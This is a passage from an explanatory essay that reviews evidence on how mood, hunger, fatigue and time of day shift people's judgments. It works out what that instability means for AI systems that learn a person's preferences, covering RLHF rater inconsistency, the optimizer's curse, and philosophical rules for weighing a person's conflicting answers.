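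These data can't rule out an effect of mood, because rain may not make most people sad. Yap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Mood on Judgments of Subjective Well-Being*, therefore ran nine studies of whether mood affects how people judge their lives, each with 118 to 401 people. Most found no significant effect, and the significant effects were much smaller than in the earlier research.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from a survey that questions the same Australians every year. In *Subjective Wellbeing: Why Weather Matters*, Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden (2016) compared each person's answers across years and found that the weather on the day affected those answers about as much as acquiring a mild disability did. They argue that weather matters because judging one's whole life is hard, which fits Schwarz and Clore's explanation. It's not clear why they found an effect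 when a much larger American sample showed almost none, though comparing people with themselves removes the lasting differences between people that can hide a small effect.

### What people would pay after a sad film

Hanley, Boyce and colleagues (2017), in *Sad or happy?*, used film clips to put people in a happy, sad or neutral mood before a choice experiment about water quality and fish populations on the coast of New Zealand. Mood had no significant effect on what they valued, how much they said they would pay for these public goods or how randomly they chose.

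One explanation for a result like this is that the films didn't change people's moods for long enough. *The Effects of Emotions on Stated Preferences for Environmental Change* (Xu, Czajkowski and colleagues, 2024) tested this by repeating the experiment with 298 people and filming their faces. Software estimated their emotions from their expressions while they watched the clips and chose between beaches. People said they felt happier with the happy clips and sadder with the sad ones, but the software detected only the increase in happiness.

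Again, the films had no significant effect on people's choices. People who looked happy or sad while choosing also didn't have detectably different preferences from the rest. Xu and colleagues conclude that incidental emotions don't affect these values. That conclusion is too strong for an experiment with one kind of good and a sample from one university, especially since the sad clips may not have worked very well. But the experiment does rule out the simplest explanation for the earlier result, at least for happiness.

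Xu and colleagues cite other studies that found effects. In one, films that caused disgust or sadness changed people's choices. In another, people would pay more for wolf conservation after seeing a reassuring picture than after a worrying one. But the pictures may have changed how afraid people were of wolves, and that fear would be a reaction to what they were valuing rather than an incidental mood.

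Choices about risk may be more sensitive to mood. Conte, Levati and Nardi (2018), in *Risk Preferences and the Role of Emotions*, found that joviality, sadness, fear and anger all made people less averse to risk. This fits poorly with a theory in which good moods make a gamble look safe and bad moods make it look dangerous.

### Hunger and the value of food

Hunger is the usual popular explanation for the Israeli parole rulings. *A Meta-Analysis of Blood Glucose Effects on Human Decision Making* (Orquin and Kurzban, 2016) combined 42 studies of how blood sugar affects choices. If low blood sugar simply weakened self-control or clouded people's thinking, it should affect most decisions similarly.

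The effect of low blood sugar depended on whether food was at stake. People with low blood sugar were willing to pay more and work harder for food, but less willing to pay or work for other things. They also became more impatient about food and, to a lesser extent, money. This fits the idea that hunger changes what people value. There was also some evidence that low blood sugar affects careful thinking, since people with low blood sugar relied more on intuition when the decision had nothing to do with food.

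These results suggest that hunger could affect answers to a survey about shopping or savings. They are much weaker evidence about moral judgments, because the meta-analysis covered only willingness to pay, willingness to work, patience and decision-making styles.

Evidence about hungry judges comes from Ramadan, when observant Muslims don't eat or drink between dawn and sunset. Mehmood, Seror and Chen (2023), in *Ramadan Fasting Increases Leniency in Judges from Pakistan and India*, studied roughly half a million cases and 10,000 judges. They could compare longer fasts with shorter ones because the length of the daily fast varies with latitude and the season Ramadan falls in. Muslim judges acquitted more defendants when the fast was longer.

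The extra acquittals do not look like careless mistakes. Higher courts overturned fewer of these judges' decisions, and the leniency did not lead to more reoffending.

If hunger simply made judges harsh, we would expect the opposite. But fasting for Ramadan also has a religious meaning that may encourage mercy, and it changes when people sleep and pray as well as when they eat. The study therefore shows that many hours without food need not make judges severe, but not that hunger makes them kind. This makes hunger alone a weak explanation for what happened in the Israeli hearings. The American arraignments also suggest this, because release rates there barely changed after lunch.

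### Football losses and hot days

Sunstein illustrates occasion noise with a judge who is more lenient after the local football team wins. *Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles* (Eren and Mocan, 2018) examined a similar effect in juvenile court decisions in one American state from 1996 to 2012. Judges gave longer sentences in the week after a prominent college team unexpectedly lost, and the increase fell mainly on Black defendants. Unexpected wins had no effect, so the study doesn't support the leniency in Sunstein's example.

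The timing of an unexpected defeat is unrelated to the cases before a judge, and the effect came from judges who had studied at the team's university. Both facts make an emotional explanation more plausible. However, one team has few unexpected defeats, so the result depends on a small number of games, no matter how many cases the courts heard. Researchers can also define an unexpected defeat and group judges and defendants in many ways. The finding needs a test in another state, with the definitions fixed in advance.

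A similar claim about temperature did badly in such a test. *Temperature and Decisions* (Heyes and Saberian, 2019) reported that American immigration judges made 6.55% fewer decisions in favour of applicants when the outdoor temperature was 10°F higher, even though the judges worked indoors. Heyes and Saberian suggested that heat affects mood and willingness to take risks.

Spamann, who had also challenged the finding about sleepy judges, published a reanalysis in 2022. Correcting errors in the data and code cut the estimate by two-thirds and left it statistically indistinguishable from zero. When Spamann extended the data from 2000–2004 to 1990–2019, the estimate changed direction, and the new data ruled out an effect as large as the original one. Federal criminal sentences from 2006 to 2018 also showed no sign of a weather effect.

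### The same person in different moods

Suppose a moral question divides people evenly and their views follow a bell curve. If disgust made everyone harsher by 0.11 standard deviations, Landy and Goodwin's uncorrected estimate, about four people in a hundred would change sides. On the most divisive of Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's dilemmas, 20 in a hundred changed sides within about a week. An average effect of disgust that small would explain only a small part of those reversals, even if everyone were disgusted on one of the two days they answered and not on the other.

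That figure misses any opposite reactions that cancel each other out, so it is better to record the same people's moods and answers on several occasions. Eid and Diener (2004), in *Global Judgments of Subjective Well-Being*, did this with students at four-week intervals, using a model that separates people's lasting levels from temporary changes. The students' life satisfaction varied much less between occasions than their mood did.

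For moral judgment, indirect evidence comes from a study in which American online workers answered CNI dilemmas twice, a month apart. Gawronski and Ng report test-retest correlations of 0.81 for sensitivity to consequences and 0.84 for sensitivity to norms, the only measure that happy music changed. If people's moods on the two days were unrelated, mood, tiredness and random noise together accounted for only about 16% of the variance in sensitivity to norms. Reluctance to act was much less stable, at 0.41, partly because the dilemmas measured it less precisely.

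These scores combine each person's answers to many dilemmas. A bad mood could therefore still change Ruth's choice between two patients she considers almost equally deserving, while her general respect for moral rules stays about the same as it was a month before.

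## How far apart would two AIs be if each learned a person's preferences on a different day?

If Ruth's choice between two nearly equal patients can change from one day to the next, an AI that learns from her choices can also behave differently depending on the day it learns from. Two AIs that each copied the same person's answers on a different day would disagree on roughly one hard question in five. The time of day seems to explain little of this, because people are inconsistent even at the same time of day. Many of the disagreements would matter little to the person, since she values the options almost equally. They matter more when an AI searches many options for the highest-scoring one, or applies one day's answers to thousands of cases.

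### Models of the same person from different sessions

The most direct evidence comes from a study by Keswani and colleagues, published in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference, in March 2026. Participants chose between pairs of kidney patients described by eight details, such as years on the waiting list and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 pairs and took about 22 minutes, with about 45 hours between sessions. The results cover the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, out of 1,227 who passed the attention checks. People who kept returning may have been more careful than those who stopped.

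On the six repeated pairs, people departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. Keswani and colleagues also trained a simple model on each person's answers from each session, then compared the models' predictions for 10,000 other pairs. Agreement between models of the same person, corrected for chance, fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (correlation −0.12), so models from sessions a week apart differed only a little more than models from sessions two days apart. If lasting changes of mind were the main cause of these differences, we would expect a stronger relationship with time.

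A similar comparison by Boerstler and colleagues also gives only modest evidence of inconsistency. Disagreement between models of the same real person was about seven to nine percentage points higher, depending on the type of model, than disagreement between models of a simulated person who never wavered.

Keswani and colleagues divided participants into four groups using two median splits, one on how stable their answers to the repeated pairs were and the other on how well the models from their different sessions agreed.

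| Answers to repeated pairs | Models from different sessions | People |
|---|---|---|
| More stable | More alike | 147 |
| More stable | Less alike | 49 |
| Less stable | More alike | 55 |
| Less stable | Less alike | 153 |

People with stable answers tended to rely on fewer details in later sessions. Keswani and colleagues suggest these people may have been saving mental effort or worked out what mattered to them. Ordinary tiredness from a 22-minute session should have worn off before the next one, although boredom with the task might not have. People in the least stable group considered many details throughout, and the weight they gave each detail changed a lot.

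### How well the models predicted people

To see how instability affects an AI's accuracy, the researchers trained a separate neural network for each person on 80% of that person's answers and tested it on the rest. Errors were 16 percentage points more common for the least stable group than for the most stable group. The two mixed groups had error rates about 11 points lower than the least stable group.

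The researchers also trained a single language model, GPT-2, on half of everyone's answers. The gap between the most and least stable groups narrowed to five points, but the pooled model made more errors than the individual models for every group. For the gap to narrow that much, its error rate for the most stable people must have been at least 11 points higher than that of the individual models.

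The 16-point gap does not mean that the AI misunderstood unstable people's values by that much, because even a perfect model of Ruth's lasting position would be wrong whenever she departed from her usual answer. Some of the gap may also come from how the researchers grouped people. They measured the similarity of a person's models by adding up the agreement between consecutive sessions. Unless they adjusted for the number of sessions, people who completed three would tend to score lower than people who completed five. Their networks would also have learned from about 144 answers instead of 240, and so would make more errors even if their answers were equally consistent.

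In another test, Keswani and colleagues trained a network on one session and measured its errors on later ones. For the least stable group, errors rose with the number of questions since training when the network had learned from the first, third or fourth session. The result for the second session narrowly missed statistical significance. The rise was slow, and most of the errors were there from the start. According to the study's regression, each doubling of the number of questions since training added roughly 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points to these networks' initial error rates of about 20% to 27%.

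### From unstable answers to disagreement

Suppose Ruth gives her usual answer to a pair with probability p each time, and her answers on different days are independent. Two snapshots of her (the answers she gives on two occasions) will differ on that pair if she gives her usual answer on the first day and the other on the second, or the reverse:

chance of disagreement = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

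This is how a stability of 86% on the hard kidney pairs became a 24% chance of disagreement for a typical person, and about 20% on average. To see why the average is lower, imagine that half of the participants were 72% stable and half were 100% stable, which matches the real average and standard deviation (14 percentage points). The first half would disagree with themselves 40% of the time and the second half never, for an average of 20%. The general formula subtracts the variance of p:

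average disagreement = 2 × (0.86 × 0.14 − 0.14²) = 20%

Each participant saw a pair at most 20 times, so these stabilities are estimates. Correcting for this would raise the result by about one percentage point. The 6% to 20% figure from Keswani and colleagues understates how often two snapshots would differ. By the same formula, a person who departs from her usual answer 6% of the time will give different answers on two occasions 11% of the time. For a person who departs from it 20% of the time, the figure is 32%.

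These figures describe an AI that copies each answer. Most systems instead use all of a person's answers to estimate what she values, which can make two AIs more alike or less. Suppose that by Ruth's lasting weights, one patient scores 1.8 points higher than the other, which corresponds to p = 0.86. An AI estimates this gap from one session, with errors that follow a bell curve and have a standard deviation of 1. It favours the higher-scoring patient 96% of the time, so two such AIs disagree 7% of the time. If the standard deviation were 2, they would disagree 30% of the time, more often than two AIs that copy her answers.

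Asking Ruth more questions in one sitting would reduce the part of this error that comes from noise, but not the part that comes from a state, such as fatigue, that lasts the whole session.

### How much could the hour add?

Jiang and colleagues found an average difference of g = 0.056 between morning and afternoon in cheating tasks, so this figure is only a rough stand-in for an effect on moral judgment. If moral views followed a bell curve and everyone's shifted by that much, an evenly split choice would become about 52 to 48.

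Such a shift would hardly matter for an AI that learns from one person. Suppose Ruth's chance of giving her usual answer fell from 86% in the morning to 84% in the afternoon. An AI that learned her answer one morning and another that learned it one afternoon would disagree 25.5% of the time (0.86 × 0.16 + 0.84 × 0.14). Two AIs that learned it on different mornings would disagree 24% of the time, so nearly all of the disagreement comes from Ruth's ordinary inconsistency.

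This calculation is only an illustration. It assumes that time of day affects everyone the same way, but it may affect morning people and evening people differently.

### What a disagreement costs

Two AIs can disagree often and still do little harm, because people waver most between options they value almost equally. One way to measure the harm is to score the patients by Ruth's own lasting weights. If an AI copies a single answer of hers, its average loss on a pair is the gap between the two patients' scores multiplied by the chance that she gave her less usual answer.

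The table uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn gaps into probabilities. It also converts each loss into life years, using Ruth's weight of 0.15 per year from the earlier example.

| Gap in score | Chance of usual answer | Two snapshots differ | Average loss | Loss in life years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 50% | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| 1.3 | 79% | 34% | 0.28 | 1.9 |
| 1.8 | 86% | 24% | 0.26 | 1.7 |
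| 5.0 | 99% | 1% | 0.03 | 0.2 |

Two snapshots differ most often when the gap is 0.1, but then it hardly matters which patient the AI picks. When the gap is 5, a mistake would be serious but almost never happens. The average loss is largest for gaps of about 1.3, where mistakes are fairly common and fairly serious. The typical hard pair in the kidney study has a gap of 1.8, which is close to this peak, so those disagreements are not just ties.

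Developers can't avoid the problem by asking only easy questions because, as Boerstler and colleagues point out, the hard pairs reveal the most about where a person switches from one option to the other. An AI therefore has to learn that switching point from the least reliable answers.

Even near-ties can matter when an AI makes the same kind of decision many times. Suppose a hospital has to decide a thousand times which of two types of patient gets a kidney, and Ruth would favour the first type 52% of the time. If she decided each case herself, about 480 kidneys would go to the second type. An AI that copied her answer from a day when she favoured the first type would give that type all thousand. By Ruth's weights, the two outcomes are almost equally good. But nobody in the second group would get a kidney, because of an answer that could easily have gone the other way.

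The person making a choice may be indifferent when the people affected are not, as Boerstler and colleagues also observe. This matters more when an act can't be undone. If an AI recommends the wrong film, Ruth can correct it the next evening, but she can't take back a kidney once it has been transplanted. The losses in the table are averages over many possible days, and they don't include the value of being able to ask again before acting.

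### What choosing the best option adds

So far, each AI has had only two options. Many systems compare a large number of options and pick the one with the highest estimated value. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that anyone who chooses this way should expect to be disappointed. Even if each estimate is right on average, the top option probably ranks first partly because its estimate was too high.

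To see the size of the effect, suppose that Ruth's snapshot gives each option a score, which is its lasting value to her plus an error. Both parts follow a bell curve and are independent of each other. The reliability r is the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting values. If an option scores 10 points above average, its lasting value will be only 10 × r points above average, on average. Two results follow:

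gain obtained ÷ gain possible with perfect knowledge = √r

apparent gain ÷ gain obtained = 1 ÷ r

With r = 0.66, the test-retest correlation for sacrificial dilemmas, the AI gets 81% of the possible gain and overstates that gain by a factor of 1.5. Suppose there are 16 options and their scores have a standard deviation of 10. The highest of 16 random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the AI's pick will appear to be 17.7 points better than the average option but will really be 11.7 points better. With perfect knowledge, the AI could have found an option 14.4 points better than the average option.

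The same numbers apply to two AIs that learned from Ruth on different days. By Ruth's lasting values, their picks are equally good on average, and both fall 2.7 points short of what was possible. But judged by Thursday's snapshot, the option that Monday's AI picked is worth 11.7 points and the one that Thursday's AI picked is worth 17.7, so Monday's AI seems to have made a six-point mistake. Judged by Monday's snapshot, Thursday's AI would seem to have made an equally large one.

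Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested this arithmetic on a different problem. Language models rewrote their own instructions, and the researchers compared each rewrite's score on a small set of test questions with its score on other questions. When the small set had 16 questions, the rewrite that scored highest on it kept only 1% to 51% of its apparent advantage over the average rewrite. A bell-curve calculation like the one above predicted this share to within about six percentage points on average, but it was too optimistic when a few rewrites were disastrously bad.

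The 0.66 figure is the weakest part of the example. It measures how consistently people keep their positions relative to one another on a single dilemma, whereas the calculation requires the consistency of one person's scores across many options, which could be higher or lower. If a mood made Ruth rate every option five points lower, the correlation across people could fall, but her ranking of the options would stay the same. But if the options were all similar, their lasting values might differ much less than people's views do. If error contributed twice as much variance as lasting values, r would be 0.33, and the AI would obtain 58% of the possible gain and overstate it threefold.

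The bell-curve assumption also understates how wrong an AI can be when it searches among extreme options. Suppose a snapshot overstates the weight that Ruth gives to each life year by 0.05. The error is only 0.5 points for two patients who differ by ten years, but it grows to three points for two who differ by 60 years, which is far outside the range she was asked about. An AI that looks for the highest score will tend to pick cases where the error is large.

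According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), if very large errors are more common than very large true values, searching for ever higher scores eventually selects mostly for error. The true value of the chosen options may then stop rising or even fall. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) notes that researchers have seen true quality rise and then fall when a language model's answers are chosen by estimated quality, and that a model with bell-curve errors can't reproduce the fall. When very large errors are this common, an AI could obtain much less than 81% of the possible gain.

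### Raters who contradict themselves

Language models go through this kind of optimisation when developers train them on human feedback. Raters compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Each rating records a rater's judgment at one moment, and developers rarely ask the same rater the same question twice.

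*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports one of the few such tests. Ten people compared pairs of AI answers to their own requests, then judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. They did so for 59% of the preferences that were slight the first time and 74% of those that were strong. We would expect this pattern from near-ties, but with so few comparisons the difference could be due to chance. Some people may also have switched to "about the same" rather than to the other answer.

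The researchers then kept only the strong preferences for their reward model. It predicted 72.8% of them, about the rate at which people repeated their own strong preferences.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many ratings don't record a preference. In PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies, they found 44 cases in which the same person's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points. One person scored a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers judged that in 57% of the 44 cases the content gave people no basis for a preference, and that in another 32% people had formed a preference on the spot. These percentages describe only the inconsistent cases and depend on how the researchers classified them.

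The same researchers looked at PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a request to an AI is. Raters who were less consistent across similar requests scored harm about 13 points lower on a scale of 0 to 100. Leaving out the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency pushes the results towards leniency rather than cancelling out.

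Part of this has a less worrying explanation. Someone who rates nearly every request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so consistent raters tend to be harsh ones even if inconsistency has no effect on anyone's judgment. Leaving people out also makes each majority smaller and easier to overturn. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether removing inconsistent raters would produce better reward models. Still, the 18.6% does show that the verdicts depend heavily on whose ratings developers keep.

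### Shifts that more raters cannot cancel

With many ratings, independent changes in both directions mostly cancel out, but a shift that the raters share does not. An effect too small to matter for a model of one person could therefore matter for a model trained on thousands of people.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply this reasoning to raters under stress, for example because they have to read about violence or abuse. In one example, a fifth of the ratings come from stressed raters, whose stress makes them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a certain kind of answer. The overall preference for such answers then rises by three points (0.2 × 15), say from 50% to 53%.

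Training can enlarge a shift like this. In a standard model of the process, the odds of producing one answer instead of another are multiplied by

e^(change in reward gap ÷ λ)

where λ is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the original language model. A shift from 50% to 53% changes the reward gap by 0.12. If the language model originally produced two answers equally often and λ is 1, it will produce the favoured one 53% of the time after training. If λ is 0.1, it will do so 77% of the time. Under the same weak penalty, the 52–48 split from the example about the hour would become about 71–29. These results assume perfect training and only two possible answers.

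Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present the effect of stress as a hypothesis and have not measured it in a real system. Most of the evidence on stressful working conditions comes from content moderators, not from people who compare AI answers. The experiments on mood and lost sleep give little reason to expect a 15-point shift from an ordinary bad day, though none of them involved months of distressing work.

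Some evidence suggests that raters change how they work over time. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 at the start to between 1.7 and 1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches, though the increase was clear for only two of the three people. Agreement among the three also fell most steeply in the late batches, which fits fatigue or boredom. But longer runs can also occur when similar texts happen to appear in a row.

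Raters can also move closer to one another. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two people scored a set of texts a second time. Their new scores had a correlation of 0.68 with each other, higher than either person's new scores had with their own earlier ones. They may have come to understand the task in the same way. If so, two AIs trained on the first and second rounds would differ because the raters' understanding had converged, and counting inconsistent answers would not show whether the second round was better.

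### When an AI keeps learning

An AI can keep learning after the first session. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) describes agents that keep a record of a user's preferences and revise it as new feedback comes in, because those preferences may drift. Revising the record helps if Ruth has changed her mind, but if she has only wavered, the agent may replace a good record with a worse one.

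Suppose her lasting position stays the same and she gives her usual answer 86% of the time. An agent that always adopts her latest answer will predict her next one correctly 76% of the time, while an agent that sticks to her usual answer will be right 86% of the time. If her talk with the friend on dialysis has permanently reversed her view, the agent that adopts her latest answer will still be right 76% of the time once it has heard from her again, but the one that keeps her old answer will be right only 14% of the time.

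## Which of a person's changing answers should count?

An AI with a perfect record of Ruth's answers would still have to decide which of them to act on. Philosophers and economists have proposed several rules. The AI could follow her latest answer, average them all, trust the ones she gives in good conditions, or work out what she would want on reflection. Every rule gives the wrong result in some cases, and sometimes no answer should take priority over the others.

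Suppose a friend on dialysis asks Ruth for a lift to hospital three mornings a week for six months. At eight in the morning, after a good night's sleep, Ruth tells her AI assistant to accept. At eleven that night, worn out, she tells it to refuse. She has learned nothing new since, and the assistant hasn't replied to her friend yet.

### The latest answer or the average

Ruth's latest answer is the refusal. By following it, the assistant avoids having to judge her state of mind, and she keeps control of her own time. For some decisions, following the latest answer is clearly right. If Ruth had agreed to an operation in the morning and refused it at night, the fact that she was less tired in the morning would not entitle a surgeon to operate. But nobody is about to do anything to Ruth here, and her refusal came last only because the assistant was slow to reply. If her friend had needed an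 answer by noon, Ruth would have accepted.

The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *Reasons without Persons* (2015) that rationality concerns only one time, which gives some support to counting the latest answer. On his view, what it is rational for Ruth to do at eleven depends on her beliefs and desires at eleven, and they don't have to match the ones she had at eight. She can treat her morning answer as evidence, much as she would treat advice from a sensible friend, but she doesn't have to follow it.

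On this view, Ruth's change of mind doesn't by itself show that she made a mistake. A common objection is that someone who decides afresh each time may accept, cancel and accept again, and leave her friend stranded. Hedden replies that two people can also do badly together even when each acts rationally. Hedden's view helps the assistant less than it helps Ruth. At eleven she has to act on the desires she has then, but the assistant can see both of her answers and has to choose between them.

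In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew argues that a person should take into account what her past, present and future selves value. Each self rates the options, and she chooses the one with the highest weighted average rating. Pettigrew wrote mainly about changes over years, such as how a career can change what someone cares about, but the method also applies to changes within a single day.

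Suppose Ruth's willingness to drive is +20 in the morning and −10 at night. If the morning answer has weight w and the evening answer has the rest, the average is

20w − 10(1 − w) = 30w − 10

If the morning answer has more than a third of the weight, the average is above zero and the assistant should accept. With equal weights the average is +5. But if the assistant happened to ask once in the morning and three times at night, and counted all four answers equally, the average would be −2.5 and it should refuse. The average is therefore a good guide only if the weights are well chosen, and Pettigrew leaves people considerable freedom in setting them. One reasonable choice is to give more weight to the selves who will have to do the driving.

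Averaging also requires Ruth to use the rating scale the same way each time. If tiredness makes her choose more extreme numbers without feeling more strongly, her evening answers will count for too much. Averaging works best when her answers vary randomly around a lasting position. It is harder to justify when one answer is a mistake, because the average then includes part of the mistake.

### Answers from a cool hour

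Many philosophers would trust the morning answer because Ruth was calm and rested when she gave it. Joseph Butler, an English bishop, wrote in a sermon published in 1726 that when we "sit down in a cool hour" we can't justify any pursuit to ourselves unless we believe it will add to our happiness, or at least not harm it. "A cool hour" has become shorthand for calm reflection.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls tested principles of justice against "considered judgments", setting aside judgments that people make hesitantly, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. In a 1951 paper, he had also required that competent judges reach the same verdict at other times and places.

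Rawls's conditions don't clearly favour Ruth's morning answer. She has a personal stake at both times, since the driving will take up three of her mornings a week. Applied strictly, the conditions would exclude both answers as judgments about what she owes her friend. Rawls also never meant them for personal decisions, in which a person's own interests should count.

Calm people can be mistaken too. The economist George Loewenstein has argued that when people are calm and comfortable, they underestimate how strongly hunger, pain or tiredness will affect them. He calls this an empathy gap. Ruth may forget at eight in the morning what it is like to get up at six after a late shift, just as she may find it hard at eleven at night to imagine feeling rested again.

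We would need evidence that a state makes people's answers worse before discarding the answers they give in it. There is little such evidence for moral judgment. In the nap study, students' choices in sacrificial dilemmas hardly changed between nine and five, and the large effects of disgust disappeared in replications. If Ruth judges at night that she has no duty to drive her friend, her tiredness alone is a weak reason to dismiss that judgment.

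### What a better-informed Ruth would want

Other philosophers count the answer Ruth would give if she knew more, rather than either of the answers she actually gave. In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, can vividly imagine how everyone is affected, and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent. The theory therefore excludes the effects of fatigue and mood by definition. It is better suited to deciding which patient should get a kidney than to deciding what Ruth herself wants.

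Richard Brandt proposed a test for personal desires in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). A desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. In Peter Railton's 1986 version, the standard is what a person would want their actual self to want if they were fully informed and rational. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

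Lonnie's craving comes from a temporary bodily state, and the theory explains why it is a poor guide to what is good for him. The theory is less decisive about Ruth. A fully informed Ruth would know how tiring the drives will be, how much her friend depends on them and who else could help, and these facts might favour either answer. Ruth can use the theory to decide what to find out, but an assistant can't consult the fully informed Ruth and would have to guess what she would want.

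David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) argued that there may be no single informed standpoint. To compare different lives fully, a person would have to know what each is like from the inside. Sobel pointed out that some experiences are only possible for someone who hasn't had certain others. Someone who has lived in a modern city can't know what Amish life is like for a person who has never known anything else. If she had the experiences one after another, the earlier ones would change what the later ones were like, and if she forgot each before the next, she could not compare them. Rosati added that anyone able to take in so much would be very different from the actual person, who might reasonably ask why that other person's wishes should have authority over her.

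The objection has less force for small decisions. Ruth only has to compare six months with the drives to six months without them, not whole lives. But the empathy gap raises the same problem on a smaller scale, because when she is rested she may be unable to appreciate being exhausted, and vice versa. Even if she is well informed, she could then still give different answers when rested and when tired.

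### When neither answer wins

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel give economists a rule for judging what makes people better off without deciding which of their choices reflect their true preferences. Under this rule, option x is better for a person than option y only if, in every admissible condition, she never chooses y when x is available. A condition is anything about the occasion that doesn't change the options, such as the time of day or the order in which the options appear.

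Suppose Ruth can drive three times a week, drive once a week or refuse. In the morning she ranks driving three times first, driving once second and refusing last. At night she ranks driving once first, refusing second and driving three times last.

| Pair of options | Choice when rested | Choice when tired | Bernheim and Rangel's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a week or refuse | Once a week | Once a week | Once a week is better |
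| Three times or once a week | Three times | Once a week | Neither is better |
| Three times or refuse | Three times | Refuse | Neither is better |

The ranking is incomplete, but the assistant can still use it to rule out refusing outright, because Ruth always prefers one drive a week to none. It can't tell from the ranking whether to offer one drive or three.

If the assistant counts only the morning as admissible, the gaps disappear and three drives a week comes out best, so the result depends heavily on which conditions are admissible. Bernheim and Rangel would exclude a choice when there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes look left and step into the road when traffic is coming from the right, which doesn't show that they want to be hit. By this test, the assistant could exclude Ruth's refusal if tiredness had made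 her misread the request, but not simply because she chose differently when tired.

Noise is a more serious problem for the rule, because a single slip removes a ranking. Suppose Ruth chooses one kidney patient over another 99% of the time. If she makes the choice 100 times, there is a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) that she will pick the other patient at least once, and the rule will rank neither above the other. Collecting more data would therefore leave fewer options ranked. The rule could instead require that she choose one option at least, say, 80% of the time in every admissible condition, but any such threshold is arbitrary. In the earlier example, someone chose her usual patient 86% of the time when rested and 81% after a bad night, so a threshold of 80% would rank the patients but one of 85% would not.

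If neither option is better, the assistant might wait and ask Ruth again. Waiting overnight does little harm if her friend can wait too. But if the friend needs an answer at once, silence amounts to a refusal, so declining to choose between Ruth's answers isn't always neutral.

### Can a temporary state tell people something?

Whether a state distorts an answer depends on the question. A hungry person has a good reason to want a sandwich, because it will do more for them than for someone who has just eaten. But a judge's hunger isn't a reason to deny someone parole, because eating lunch doesn't change the prisoner's case. The blood sugar research partly fits this distinction, since low blood sugar made people value food more and most other things less.

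Ruth's tiredness falls between these cases. It has no bearing on how much her friend needs the lifts, but it may be evidence about how she would cope with the driving. That evidence is stronger if she is likely to be as tired once the lifts begin. If she is exhausted most nights because she works late, her evening answer reflects something she overlooked in the morning. If she was tired only because a car alarm had kept her up, she can learn almost nothing from it about the next six months.

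A person in a low mood may see only the drawbacks of helping a friend and underestimate how much she would enjoy the company. But she may also notice that she has been agreeing to favours for years because she can't bear to disappoint anyone, which she might never have admitted when cheerful. If this still seems true to her when her mood lifts, the low mood helped her see something, even though it wasn't itself a reason to refuse.

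Some psychologists have made the stronger claim that mildly depressed people see the world more accurately than others. This idea, called "depressive realism", became well known through an experiment by Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson (1979), in which depressed students judged more accurately how little control they had over a light. Dev and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with larger samples and did not find the effect. Low mood is not a general reason to trust a person's answers more, though it may sometimes help her see something true.

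*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes preferences as having four layers: short-term wants, goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. In these terms, Ruth wants rest, has the goal of getting her friend to hospital, and thinks of herself as loyal. Tiredness could strengthen her want for rest without changing her goal or her loyalty. This makes her two answers easier to understand. It doesn't follow that the deeper layers should always take priority, because someone who never let her need for rest override her loyalty would burn out.

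Even a lasting change can be hard to interpret. Some participants in the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues relied on fewer details in later sessions. If they were saving effort, the researchers suggest, an AI should probably learn from their earlier choices, when they were considering everything. If they had worked out which details mattered to them, it should learn from the later ones. The choices look the same either way, so Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers also need to know people's reasons.

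### Are unstable moral judgments unreliable?

If Ruth judges in the morning that she ought to drive her friend and at night that she has no such duty, the issue is no longer only what she wants. One of her judgments may be false. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong build an argument on this point that runs roughly as follows:

1. Incompatible judgments about the same act in the same circumstances can't both be correct.
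2. Many people make such judgments on different days without a reason for the change.
3. They often have no independent way to tell which of the two is correct.
4. They therefore have no good grounds for trusting either.

A person whose moral judgment changes can be compared to two equally competent people who disagree. Many philosophers think that each of those two people should become less confident. Someone who contradicts her own earlier judgment can't even suppose that her earlier self was less intelligent or less well informed, unless something known to distort judgment was present on one of the occasions.

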